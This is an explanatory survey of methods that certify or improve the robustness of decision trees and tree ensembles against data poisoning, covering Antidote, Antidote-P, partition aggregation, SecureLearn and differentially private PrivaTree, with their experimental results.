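A lower score is better. For x ≤ 10 on the full data, the score is 9 × 0.346 + 4 × 0 = 3.1. When some records may be malicious, each score becomes an interval. Antidote finds the lowest upper limit among all the splits and keeps every split whose interval starts at or below it. For example, if three splits have scores of 10 to 14, 12 to 18 and 15 to 20, the lowest upper limit is 14. Antidote keeps the first two and drops the third, because its score is always higher than the first split's.

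In the 13-record example, x ≤ 10 remains the best split whichever two records the attacker added, so the prediction for 5 is robust. But the checker can't prove this because its score intervals are too wide. Even with the tightest possible class shares, the score of x ≤ 10 ranges from 0 to 5.1 and that of x ≤ 4 from 1.3 to 13.8. These intervals overlap, so the checker must also keep x ≤ 4. That split would put the input in a group of four white and four black records, where either class could be the majority.

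The overlap occurs because the calculation treats each split separately, as if the attacker could have added different records for each one. Two records are also 15% of this tiny dataset. The method does much better when malicious records are a very small share of the data and one split is clearly better than the others.

### Joining the cases or keeping them apart

If several splits might be the best, the input could end up in several different groups of records. The fast version of Antidote joins these groups into one pair before it continues. Joining (T₁, n₁) and (T₂, n₂) gives all the records in either group, with a new limit on the number of malicious ones:

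n′ = max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁)

Here T₁ \ T₂ means the records in T₁ but not in T₂. The limit has to rise because the joined pair must still describe each original group. For instance, getting back to T₂ requires removing all of T₁ \ T₂, plus up to n₂ malicious records.

Drews and colleagues show how much precision this joining can lose. In their example, the left branch has nine records, of which at most one is malicious, the input is 4, and both x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 might be the best next split. If the tree uses x ≤ 4, the input belongs with the records at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it uses x ≤ 3, the input belongs with those at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each group has five records and stands for six possible training sets, so there are 12 in total. The joined pair contains all nine records, as it did before the split, but the number that might be malicious has risen from one to n′ = 4 + 1 = 5,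 so the pair stands for 382 sets instead of 12.

The precise version treats the two groups as separate cases and analyzes each one separately. It proves that the prediction survives poisoning only if the same class wins in every case. This avoids the 370 impossible training sets, but each case can produce several more at the next split, so the number of cases may grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

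Extra cases also arise because training stops when all the records at a node have the same label. With n = 2, both black records in the left branch could be malicious. The clean data there would then contain only white records, and the path would end. Antidote has to follow both this possibility and the one in which training continues. With n = 1, it can rule out an all-white group because at least one black record must be genuine.

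### What Antidote could prove

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on a small dataset of iris flowers, two tumour datasets, and the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. The trees had one to four levels of tests. For each dataset and depth, they began with n = 1 and doubled it until no proof succeeded, then searched between the last two values. They counted an attempt as failed if it was inconclusive, ran out of memory or took more than an hour.

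The digit model learned from 13,007 images. For a decision tree with two levels of tests, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would stay the same if up to 64 of the training images were malicious. It took about 800 seconds per prediction on average, and each proof covered about 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets. Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that the prediction for one image of a 7 would stay the same with up to 192 malicious training images.

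Work on the instability of tree training shows that small changes to the data can produce a very different tree. These proofs show that some predictions stay the same even if the tree changes. But they cover only a small amount of poison, since 64 images are 0.5% of the training data. The other 62 predictions may also be robust, because Antidote is sound but not complete.

Antidote can prove more predictions robust if it keeps the cases apart, but this takes more time and memory. In the main results, Drews and colleagues counted a prediction as proved if either method succeeded, as if running both at once.

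Drews and colleagues also tested black-and-white versions of the digits, which are easier for Antidote because each of the 784 pixels allows only one test, giving at most 784 candidate splits at a node. Grey pixels can have 256 values, which allows up to about 200,000 splits. Many neighbouring thresholds have nearly identical scores, so more splits might be the best one.

Robustness is harder to prove for deeper trees, because Antidote has to assume that all n malicious records could lie on the input's side of every split. If 64 of the 13,007 images could be malicious, they make up about 0.5% of the full set, but could make up 1% of the input's group after one even split and 2% after two. The intervals therefore widen at every level, and the number of cases grows too.

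### Flipped, missing and altered records

Removing records from T accounts for those an attacker may have added, but an attacker may also have deleted or changed records. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extend Antidote to these cases as Antidote-P. The tool is also meant to cover honest errors and social bias, such as a survey that missed a poor neighbourhood or managers who rated women unfairly.

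The procedure stays mostly the same, but the intervals change. For the group of seven white and two black records, two malicious changes have these effects:

| What may have happened to the data | What the checker allows for | Share of white records |
|---|---|---|
| Someone added 2 records | removing up to 2 | 71% to 100% |
| 2 records are missing | adding up to 2 | 64% to 82% |
| Someone flipped 2 labels | flipping up to 2 back | 56% to 100% |
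| Someone altered 2 records | adding up to 2 and removing up to 2 | 56% to 100% |

For missing records, there may be infinitely many possible clean datasets, because a missing record could have any feature values. Trying them all is impossible even in principle. But the class shares depend only on the missing labels. If a group has N records, c of them white, and up to m are missing, the white share lies between

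c / (N + m) and (c + m) / (N + m)

Meyer and colleagues have no separate rule for altered features. Their combination of missing and added records covers this attack, because removing an altered record and restoring the original undoes the change. The added record can also have a different label, so they assume a stronger attacker than one who can alter only features.

A user can also restrict which records may be wrong. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a company trains a tree on nine past applicants. The tree tests whether an applicant scored more than 3. All four applicants with lower scores were rejected, while four of the five with higher scores were accepted. The company suspects that it wrongly rejected at most one Black applicant, which could affect only the records with scores of 1 and 8. Correcting either one leaves the same split in place, and the share of accepted applicants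 in the higher group is either 80% or 100%, so the tree would accept a new applicant with a score of 7 in every case.

### How much poison the extension can handle

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on census data, the black-and-white digits, survey data about drug use, and COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. For each dataset, they chose the smallest depth beyond which another level of tests raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. The table shows the share of test predictions that the tool proved robust:

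| Dataset | Training records | Levels of tests | 0.1% missing | 0.1% flipped | 0.1% altered | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 81.9% | 71.5% | 52.9% | 3.0% |
| Census | 32,561 | 2 | 86.9% | 72.9% | 72.8% | out of memory |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 2 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 38% |

(The figures for altered records come from tests that allowed 0.1% missing and 0.1% added records together. For COMPAS, the text of the paper gives 50.5% instead of the 52.9% in its results table.)

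The percentages can make the proofs look stronger than they are. In the drug data, 0.1% is a single record and 1% is about 12. The proofs also don't show that a prediction is correct. The COMPAS tree classified only 64% of the test records correctly, so many of its certified predictions may be wrong.

Flipped labels are harder to handle than missing records because a flip removes a record from one class and adds it to the other. Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the first split separates the classes. The average impurity after that split is 0.30 for the census data, 0.35 for the drug data and 0.45 for COMPAS, where 0.5 is an even mix. Changing a few COMPAS records can therefore easily make a different split the best. Impurity doesn't explain why the tool proved fewer predictions robust on the census data than on the drug data, but the census tree's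 extra level of tests may.

That extra level can matter a great deal. The next table shows the share of predictions proved robust to 0.1% flipped labels:

| Levels of tests | COMPAS | Drug use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 8.5% |

For trees with three levels of tests, the tool could prove almost nothing about the drug data, even for an attacker who had flipped only one label. Many trees used in practice are much deeper.

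The time and memory needed also rise quickly with the share of flipped labels. On the census data, certifying one prediction against 0.1% flipped labels took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 gigabytes of memory. At 0.4% it took 13.5 minutes and 9.7 gigabytes, and at 0.6% almost an hour and a half and 60 gigabytes. On the other datasets, certifying a prediction usually took less than a tenth of a second. Meyer and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of distinct feature values, each of which adds a candidate split. The census data has 22,100 of them, compared with 219 for the drug data and 53 for COMPAS.

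These amounts of poison are far below those in the Timber attack, which flipped up to 10% of the labels. Tajalli and colleagues planted a backdoor in XGBoost by poisoning 1% of the training data. With that much poison, Antidote-P could prove little even for much simpler models.

### Predictions that remain undecided

A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. To find out how many uncertified predictions are really vulnerable, Meyer and colleagues took 100 people from the COMPAS test data, flipped random training labels 10,000 times and retrained the tree each time:

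| Labels flipped | Predictions proved robust | Predictions that random flips changed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.3% | 4% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 15% | 82% |
| 3% | 0% | 32% | 68% |

Imprecise intervals and a weak search probably both contribute to the wide gap. Random flips usually do much less harm to a tree than chosen ones, so a search that chose its flips to change one prediction would probably succeed more often. Meyer and colleagues recommend developing such a search.

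Similar searches exist for other models. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, estimate each record's influence on a prediction to find a small set whose removal would change it. They often found relatively small sets for simple text classifiers. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, do the same for changed labels and report that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training records could always change a prediction. Both methods require a convex loss, so they don't work on decision trees. Such a set gives an upper limit on how much poison a prediction can withstand, while a certificate gives a lower limit. These two limits are still far apart for most of the COMPAS predictions.

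### Different proofs for different people

The share of certified predictions can differ greatly between groups of people. When up to 0.4% of the COMPAS labels (about 18 records) could be wrong, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and none of the Black people in the test data.

This could be a flaw of the method rather than a property of the data, so Meyer and colleagues compared the method with their random search. The search also found more vulnerable predictions among Black people. With 3% of the labels flipped, it changed the predictions for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. The sample had only 100 people, so each group was small and the exact percentages are uncertain.

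Meyer and colleagues note that the best split separates the labels of White women better than those of Black people, with an average impurity of 0.41 compared with 0.46. This can be only part of the explanation, because everyone's data went into training the same tree and, with a single test, a proof depends only on which side of each possible split a person falls. The groups must therefore also differ in the feature values that determine those sides.

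The results depend on which labels are assumed to be wrong. In one test, Meyer and colleagues assumed that all the errors were among Black people recorded as having reoffended, which heavier policing might cause. With 0.4% of the labels in doubt, the tool certified about half the predictions in every group. From 1.1% up to at least 10.8%, it certified 32.9% of the predictions for White people and none for Black people. In another test, they assumed that all the errors were among White people recorded as not having reoffended, which lighter policing might cause. The differences between the groups nearly disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate.

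Both assumptions describe unequal policing, but they lead to very different conclusions about whose predictions are reliable. The proofs cannot show which assumption is right. The differences were much smaller on the census data, where the rate for Black men was about five percentage points below that of the other groups. At higher amounts of bias, the same was true of White women.

### Forests and boosted trees

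Antidote and Antidote-P certify single trees but not ensembles. Random forests are hard to certify because Antidote assumes that the same data always produces the same tree, whereas a forest draws random samples of the records and features. If a developer fixed the random choices of features and trained every tree on all the records, a checker could examine the trees one by one, and the forest's prediction would be safe if the checker certified the same label for a majority of them. But each tree in that majority would have to withstand all n malicious records, and forests usually contain deep trees, for which the proofs work worst. Certificates from voting avoid this by training the trees on separate parts of the data, so that each malicious record reaches only a few of them.

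In boosted trees, removing one record changes the errors from which every later tree learns. A checker would have to track this cascade effect, so counting the records in each class would no longer be enough.

More recent work has made the proofs exact, but for other models. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) expresses the training of a small neural network and its prediction as one integer program. This extends exact verification, which Kantchelian and colleagues used for altered inputs, to altered training data. The method is sound and complete, so unlike Antidote it can in principle settle every case. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes the largest number of flipped labels that a prediction can withstand, whereas earlier methods often gave only a lower bound.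 It covers neural networks and ensembles whose members learn from separate parts of the data.

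## Training methods that limit the damage from poisoned data

Proofs that ordinary tree training resists poisoning cover only small amounts of poison. A developer who expects more can clean the data before training, give each model in an ensemble only part of the data, or add randomness so that no single record has much influence. Only the last two methods come with guarantees, but they usually lower accuracy on clean data.

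### Relabelling records by their neighbours

A record with a false label often lies among records with the true one. Calzavara and colleagues tested a defence by Paudice and colleagues that uses this to repair data poisoned by Timber, their label-flipping attack:

1. For each training record, find the N records most similar to it.
2. If more than a share η of these neighbours have the same label, give the record that label.
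3. Repeat the procedure M times.

The result depends on how the developer measures similarity. In the earlier bank example, the attacker adds five payments with 90-character notes and the label "valid" to a group of 50 frauds. If similarity includes the length of the note, the five poisoned payments are one another's nearest neighbours. With N = 4, all the neighbours of a poisoned payment are also poisoned, so the defence keeps its false label. With N = 12, eight of the neighbours (67%) are real frauds, so the defence corrects the label if η is 0.6 but not if it is 0.75. A developer who doesn't know about the trigger can't tell which setting is right.

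The same rule can change correct labels. If criminals invent a new kind of fraud, the first few cases may closely resemble valid payments, and the defence would relabel them as valid.

### How much of Timber's damage the defences undid

The second defence that Calzavara and colleagues tested was a form of bagging, which means training many models on different samples of the data and letting them vote. It trained between 5 and 40 forests, each on 2.5% to 20% of the records. For both defences, they chose the settings with the best F1 score on validation data, to give the defender the best possible chance. The table shows F1 scores on the test data after Timber or its faster variant TES flipped 10% of the training labels:

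| Dataset | Before attack | Timber: no defence | Timber: neighbours | Timber: bagging | TES: no defence | TES: neighbours | TES: bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

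Each defence recovered 0.15 on average. The remaining loss averaged 0.17 for relabelling and 0.16 for bagging, about half the original damage. Performance recovered almost fully on Breast-Cancer, probably because its classes are so easy to separate that a tree with one test reaches an F1 score of 0.95. It recovered least on Musk2, where the attack had flipped the labels of about two thirds of the positives, so many of the remaining positives must have had mostly mislabelled neighbours.

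Timber selected label flips to harm an undefended forest. An attacker who expected the relabelling could flip the labels of whole groups of similar records, so that the false labels would agree with each other and relabelling might not correct them. The comparison also covers only poisoned data, so it does not show how either defence performs when there is no attack.

### SecureLearn

Calzavara and colleagues knew of no robust training method designed specifically for tree ensembles. Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, proposes a general defence called SecureLearn and tests it on random forests and single trees, among other models. It has three steps:

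1. Look at the seven nearest neighbours of each record and change its label if at least 40% of them, in practice three, agree on another one.
2. Remove records that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Add slightly altered copies of records near the decision boundary, so that the model learns to tolerate small changes.

The third step is meant to focus on the features that matter most to the model. It changes a feature with value x and importance f by

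0.01 · sign(f · x + 0.001)

Importance scores are never negative, so for features that are also never negative, such as pixel brightness, this formula always adds 0.01, even if the feature has no importance. The formula as printed therefore doesn't match its description.

Paracha poisoned 10% to 20% of the data in three ways: by flipping random labels, by relabelling outliers, and by adding mislabelled copies of records from one class. The table compares SecureLearn with the older nearest-neighbour defence after random flips of 20% of the labels. USPS is a set of handwritten digits from postal mail, and the figures are F1 scores:

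| Dataset | Forest, neighbours | Forest, SecureLearn | Single tree, neighbours | Single tree, SecureLearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80.4% | 92.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% |
| MNIST | 78.4% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| USPS | 78.8% | 88.0% | 76.1% | 78.7% |

SecureLearn did better in five of the six comparisons, though the gain was small on MNIST forests. It did slightly worse on the MNIST tree. Iris has only 150 flowers, so a few test records could explain the difference there.

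The thesis also contains errors that make its results less reliable. It reports identical scores on Iris and MNIST for a third defence, which cannot be right. It states that SecureLearn detects at least half of the poisoned records, but its table includes lower figures, such as 44.7% for single trees on USPS.

Its reported accuracy of at least 90% for every model also needs careful interpretation, because one of the models, a naive Bayes classifier, classified only about 57% of the MNIST digits correctly. Both figures can be true if accuracy counts each of the ten classes as a separate yes-or-no decision. Each misclassified digit then causes two errors in ten decisions, so 57% becomes 91.4%. Random guessing would score 82% by this measure.

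### One part of the data for each model

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit how many models a poisoned record can affect. They divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and take a vote of the models' predictions. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each record into a number, determines which part the record goes into. With 15 parts, for example, the remainder after dividing this number by 15 could identify the part.

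Adding or removing a record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 11 of the 15 models call a payment fraudulent and 4 call it valid. Each changed vote takes one from the majority and gives one to the minority, so it reduces the lead by two. After three changes the result is 8 to 7, and the payment still counts as fraud. After four it is 7 to 8. In general, the prediction is safe if the number of changed votes is at most

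r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If a tie is possible and would go to the runner-up, the calculation first subtracts one from the lead. Here r is 7/2 rounded down, which is 3.

The number of poisoned records that this covers depends on the kind of change and on what the hash function uses. Changing a record amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one, and the new version may belong to a different part. A flipped label therefore affects two parts if the hash uses the label and moves the record. If the hash uses only the features, the record stays where it is and the flip affects one part. For the 11 to 4 vote, the certificate covers these numbers of records:

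| What the attacker does | Hash uses features only | Hash uses features and label |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or removes records | 3 | 3 |
| Flips labels | 3 | 1 |
| Alters features | 1 | 1 |

The hash must depend only on the record itself. If a bank instead assigned its payments to the parts in turn, one extra payment near the start would shift all the later ones into different parts, and every vote could change. Training must also be repeatable, so a developer who uses random forests has to fix the forests' random choices in advance.

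The certificate doesn't depend on how the models work, so it also covers boosted trees. A poisoned record can disturb every later tree in the boosted ensemble trained on it, but it doesn't affect the other ensembles. *Feature partitioning*, described earlier as a defence against evasion, applies the same kind of vote counting to features instead of records.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool an ensemble trained on clean data. For instance, the vote on a payment with a long note has its own certificate. If the winning class leads by enough votes, the poisoned records cannot have changed the result.

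Levine and Feizi experimented with neural networks. On MNIST, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images, or about 0.8% of the data. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, they certified at least half against only nine.

### Votes that take more than one flip

This certificate is conservative because it assumes that a single poisoned record can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* explains that this assumption comes from treating each model as a black box. Analyzing how the models work internally can give a stronger certificate.

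If each of the 11 votes for fraud is proven to survive one flipped label in its own part, an attacker needs at least two flips to change a vote and eight to change the four votes that decide the outcome. The prediction then withstands seven flips instead of three. A tool such as Antidote-P could in principle supply these proofs for single trees, although small parts make each record more influential and the proofs harder.

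### Samples that overlap

A random forest already trains its trees on different samples, but the samples are too large to give a useful robustness certificate. Each tree usually draws as many records as the dataset contains, with replacement, so any given record is used to train about 63% of the trees. One poisoned record could therefore, in theory, change most of the votes.

Smaller samples reduce this reach. Suppose that each model draws 100 records from a dataset of 10,000, and the attacker has altered 50. The chance that a model draws none of the altered records is

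(1 − 50/10,000)¹⁰⁰ = 61%

If 90% of all possible models would choose one class when trained on clean data, at least 90% − 39% = 51% would still choose it after the attack, so the prediction does not change. A real ensemble contains a limited number of randomly trained models, so the developer can only estimate the 90%. Levine and Feizi point out that certificates from ordinary bagging, such as those of Jia and colleagues, therefore hold only with high probability.

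Hash bagging replaces the random draws with hash functions. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes it as a way to protect many predictions at once. Adding more overlapping models does not by itself make a single prediction safer. If five models each train on a separate fifth of the data and all agree, the vote withstands two added records. If 40 models each train on a fifth and every record goes to exactly eight of them, two added records can change 16 votes and three can change 24, so a unanimous vote also withstands two added records but not three.

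### Partitioned random forests in practice

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, applied partitioning to random forests. They trained 3 to 21 forests on separate parts of the data and compared them with a single forest trained on everything. The attacker flipped between 10% and 35% of the labels at random. The four datasets were balanced versions of Musk2 and Spambase, a collection of Android apps, and a set of eye scan measurements for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with 0%, 10% and 35% of the labels flipped:

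| Dataset | Training records | One forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1,628 | 91.9%, 88.4%, 69.5% | 91.1%, 89.6%, 75.7% | 88.2%, 89.0%, 81.4% |
| Android apps | 11,607 | 98.8%, 96.5%, 76.3% | 98.5%, 98.1%, 84.0% | 97.1%, 97.2%, 96.2% |
| Spambase | 2,901 | 94.9%, 91.7%, 77.5% | 93.4%, 93.1%, 83.8% | 90.1%, 90.5%, 90.2% |
| Eye scans | 864 | 69.9%, 68.1%, 52.3% | 68.8%, 68.5%, 58.6% | 67.6%, 66.2%, 58.3% |

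Under the heaviest poisoning, 21 forests did much better than one on every dataset. With 10% of the labels flipped, three forests did best of the options in the table, and 21 did worse than one on Spambase and the eye scans. A developer who expects little poison would do better to split the training data into a few large parts than into many small ones.

With 20% of the labels flipped, the single forests lost 6 to 8 percentage points, far more than the MNIST forest lost in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*.

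Partitioning probably helped in these experiments by making the forests' mistakes more independent. It did not reduce the share of poison, because if 35% of all labels are false, so are about 35% of those in each part. In an ordinary forest, one false label enters the samples of most trees and can push them all towards the same error, whereas in a partitioned ensemble it affects only one forest, and the others can outvote it.

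Anisetti and colleagues also tried three random changes to the features: setting values to zero, replacing them with values typical of the other class, and moving them outside their normal range. These lowered the accuracy of a single forest by only 0.4 points on average. The partitioned ensembles offered no benefit against these attacks. Their accuracy fell by a further 2.8 points on average as the number of forests rose from 3 to 21, because the smaller training sets did more harm than the poison.

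The method adds a step to Levine and Feizi's. After hashing, it redistributes the records among the forests in turn, so that every forest gets a training set of the same size. This weakens the certificate, because an added record can change which forests later records go to. However, the hash uses only the features, so flipping labels does not move any records. The certificate for label flips therefore still holds if the forests' random choices are fixed.

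The results in the table are measurements and do not guarantee robustness. Even if all 21 forests agree, the vote guarantees a prediction against only 10 flipped labels. On Musk2, that is 0.6% of the training labels, while the mildest attack in the experiment flipped 10%. Guaranteeing a prediction against flips to even 1% of the labels would take at least 33 forests, each trained on about 49 records. The ensembles did well against far more flips than this because the flips were random, and random flips rarely change the votes that matter most. When Calzavara and colleagues used a similar bagging defence against carefully chosen flips, the F1 score on Musk2 was 0.50.

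### Trees that depend little on any one record

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing who was in its training data. It does so by adding randomness to training, so that adding or removing one person barely changes the chance of any particular result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible trees. A training method is ε-differentially private if

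P(the tree from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(the tree from D′ is in S)

Here ε measures privacy, not the size of a change to an input. A smaller ε means more privacy and more randomness.

The same property limits poisoning. Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, use a bound by Ma and colleagues that follows in three steps:

1. The expected accuracy is the accuracy of each possible tree multiplied by the chance that training produces it, added up over all trees.
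2. If an attacker adds or removes one record, each of these chances shrinks to no less than e^(−ε) times its former value. Accuracy is never negative, so the sum cannot shrink by more than this either.
3. The same argument applies again for each further record, so after k records

expected accuracy after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · expected accuracy on clean data

Suppose that a private tree has an expected accuracy of 90%, with ε = 0.1, and the attacker adds five records. The floor is

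0.9 · e^(−0.5) = 0.546, or about 55%

With six records, the floor falls to 49%, which is worse than guessing between two equally common classes. A flipped label counts as one removed record and one added record, so five flips lower the floor to 33%.

Unlike a vote certificate, this guarantee covers the average accuracy over all the trees that training might produce, so a single tree can do worse, and it does not show which predictions are safe. The bound depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share. Five poisoned records have the same effect on it in a dataset of a thousand as in one of a million, although an attacker can usually add more to the larger dataset.

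### How PrivaTree spends its privacy budget

Vos and colleagues developed a learner called PrivaTree. Every use of the data during training takes up part of ε, so the learner has to use it sparingly:

1. Divide the range of each numerical feature into ten equal intervals and consider only the nine thresholds between them.
2. Choose a threshold at random, with purer splits more likely to win.
3. At each leaf, choose the label at random, with a strong preference for the majority.

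Each record passes through only one node per level, so the privacy budget needed for the splits grows with the tree's depth rather than its number of nodes. On a small dataset, a four-level tree with a total budget of ε = 0.1 would use 0.05 to label the leaves and 0.0125 for the splits at each level. When there is enough data, PrivaTree uses less of the budget on the leaves and more on finding good splits.

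The random choice of splits resembles Hara and Yoshida's stable learner, but differential privacy also limits the effect of the worst possible record.

PrivaTree's protection substantially reduces accuracy. Across the benchmark datasets, PrivaTree had an average accuracy of 64.9% at ε = 0.1, compared with 76.2% for ordinary four-level trees. The loss varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.8% on forest cover types, but from 92.9% to 57.8% on a telecommunications dataset called pol. Accuracy generally fell less on large datasets, because the random choices matter less when one split is clearly better than the others for many records.

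The guarantees are weak in practice. Vos and colleagues calculated them for 16 balanced datasets with two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. With ε = 0.1 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the guaranteed accuracy was below 50% on all of them. With ε = 0.01, it rose above 50% on three, and the highest was 52.9%. But this setting made the trees so random that their accuracy on clean data was below 60% on 15 of the 16 datasets.

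### A backdoor that PrivaTree mostly resisted

PrivaTree did much better in a test against a real attack. Vos and colleagues trained trees to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 11,200 images. The attacker added copies of zeros with a small pattern in the corner and the label "one", so that the tree would mistake zeros with that pattern for ones. With 0.01% of the training set poisoned, or about one image, this backdoor worked almost every time on an ordinary tree. On PrivaTree, it worked less than 20% of the time on average, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

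The theory promises far less. Accuracy cannot fall below a certain floor, and by the same argument the backdoor's success rate cannot rise above

1 − e^(−kε) · (1 − success rate without poisoning)

With 112 poisoned images, this limit is at least 67% for ε = 0.01 and practically 100% for ε = 0.1, although both versions resisted the attack about equally well. The random choices apparently made a tree unlikely to test the corner pixels at all, but the bound does not rule out a more effective attack.

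The ordinary tree classified 99.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.1% for PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 and 77.7% with ε = 0.01. The stronger guarantee at ε = 0.01 thus lowered accuracy by another 17 points without much visible benefit against this backdoor.

### What the defences cost without an attack

The studies used different datasets and models, so their figures give only a rough idea of how the costs compare:

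| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean data | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SecureLearn | about 3 points | nothing |
| 3 partitioned forests | 0.3 to 1.5 points | at most 1 flipped label per prediction |
| 21 partitioned forests | 1.7 to 4.8 points | at most 10 flipped labels per prediction |
| PrivaTree, ε = 0.1 | 11.3 points on average | expected accuracy of at least e^(−0.1k) times the clean value |

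The 3-point loss given for SecureLearn may be too low. If Paracha measured it on the scale that counts each class separately, it would correspond to a loss of about 15 points of ordinary accuracy on a dataset with ten classes.

Partitioned forests offer the most protection relative to their drawbacks in these experiments, and they can certify individual predictions, but they need enough data to divide. With 21 forests, each trained on about 550 records from the Android dataset but only about 41 from the eye scans, where even the partitioned ensemble lost 9 points when 35% of the labels were false. PrivaTree produces a single small tree that a person can read, and it also protects the privacy of the training data. These benefits may outweigh its drawbacks in medicine or lending.
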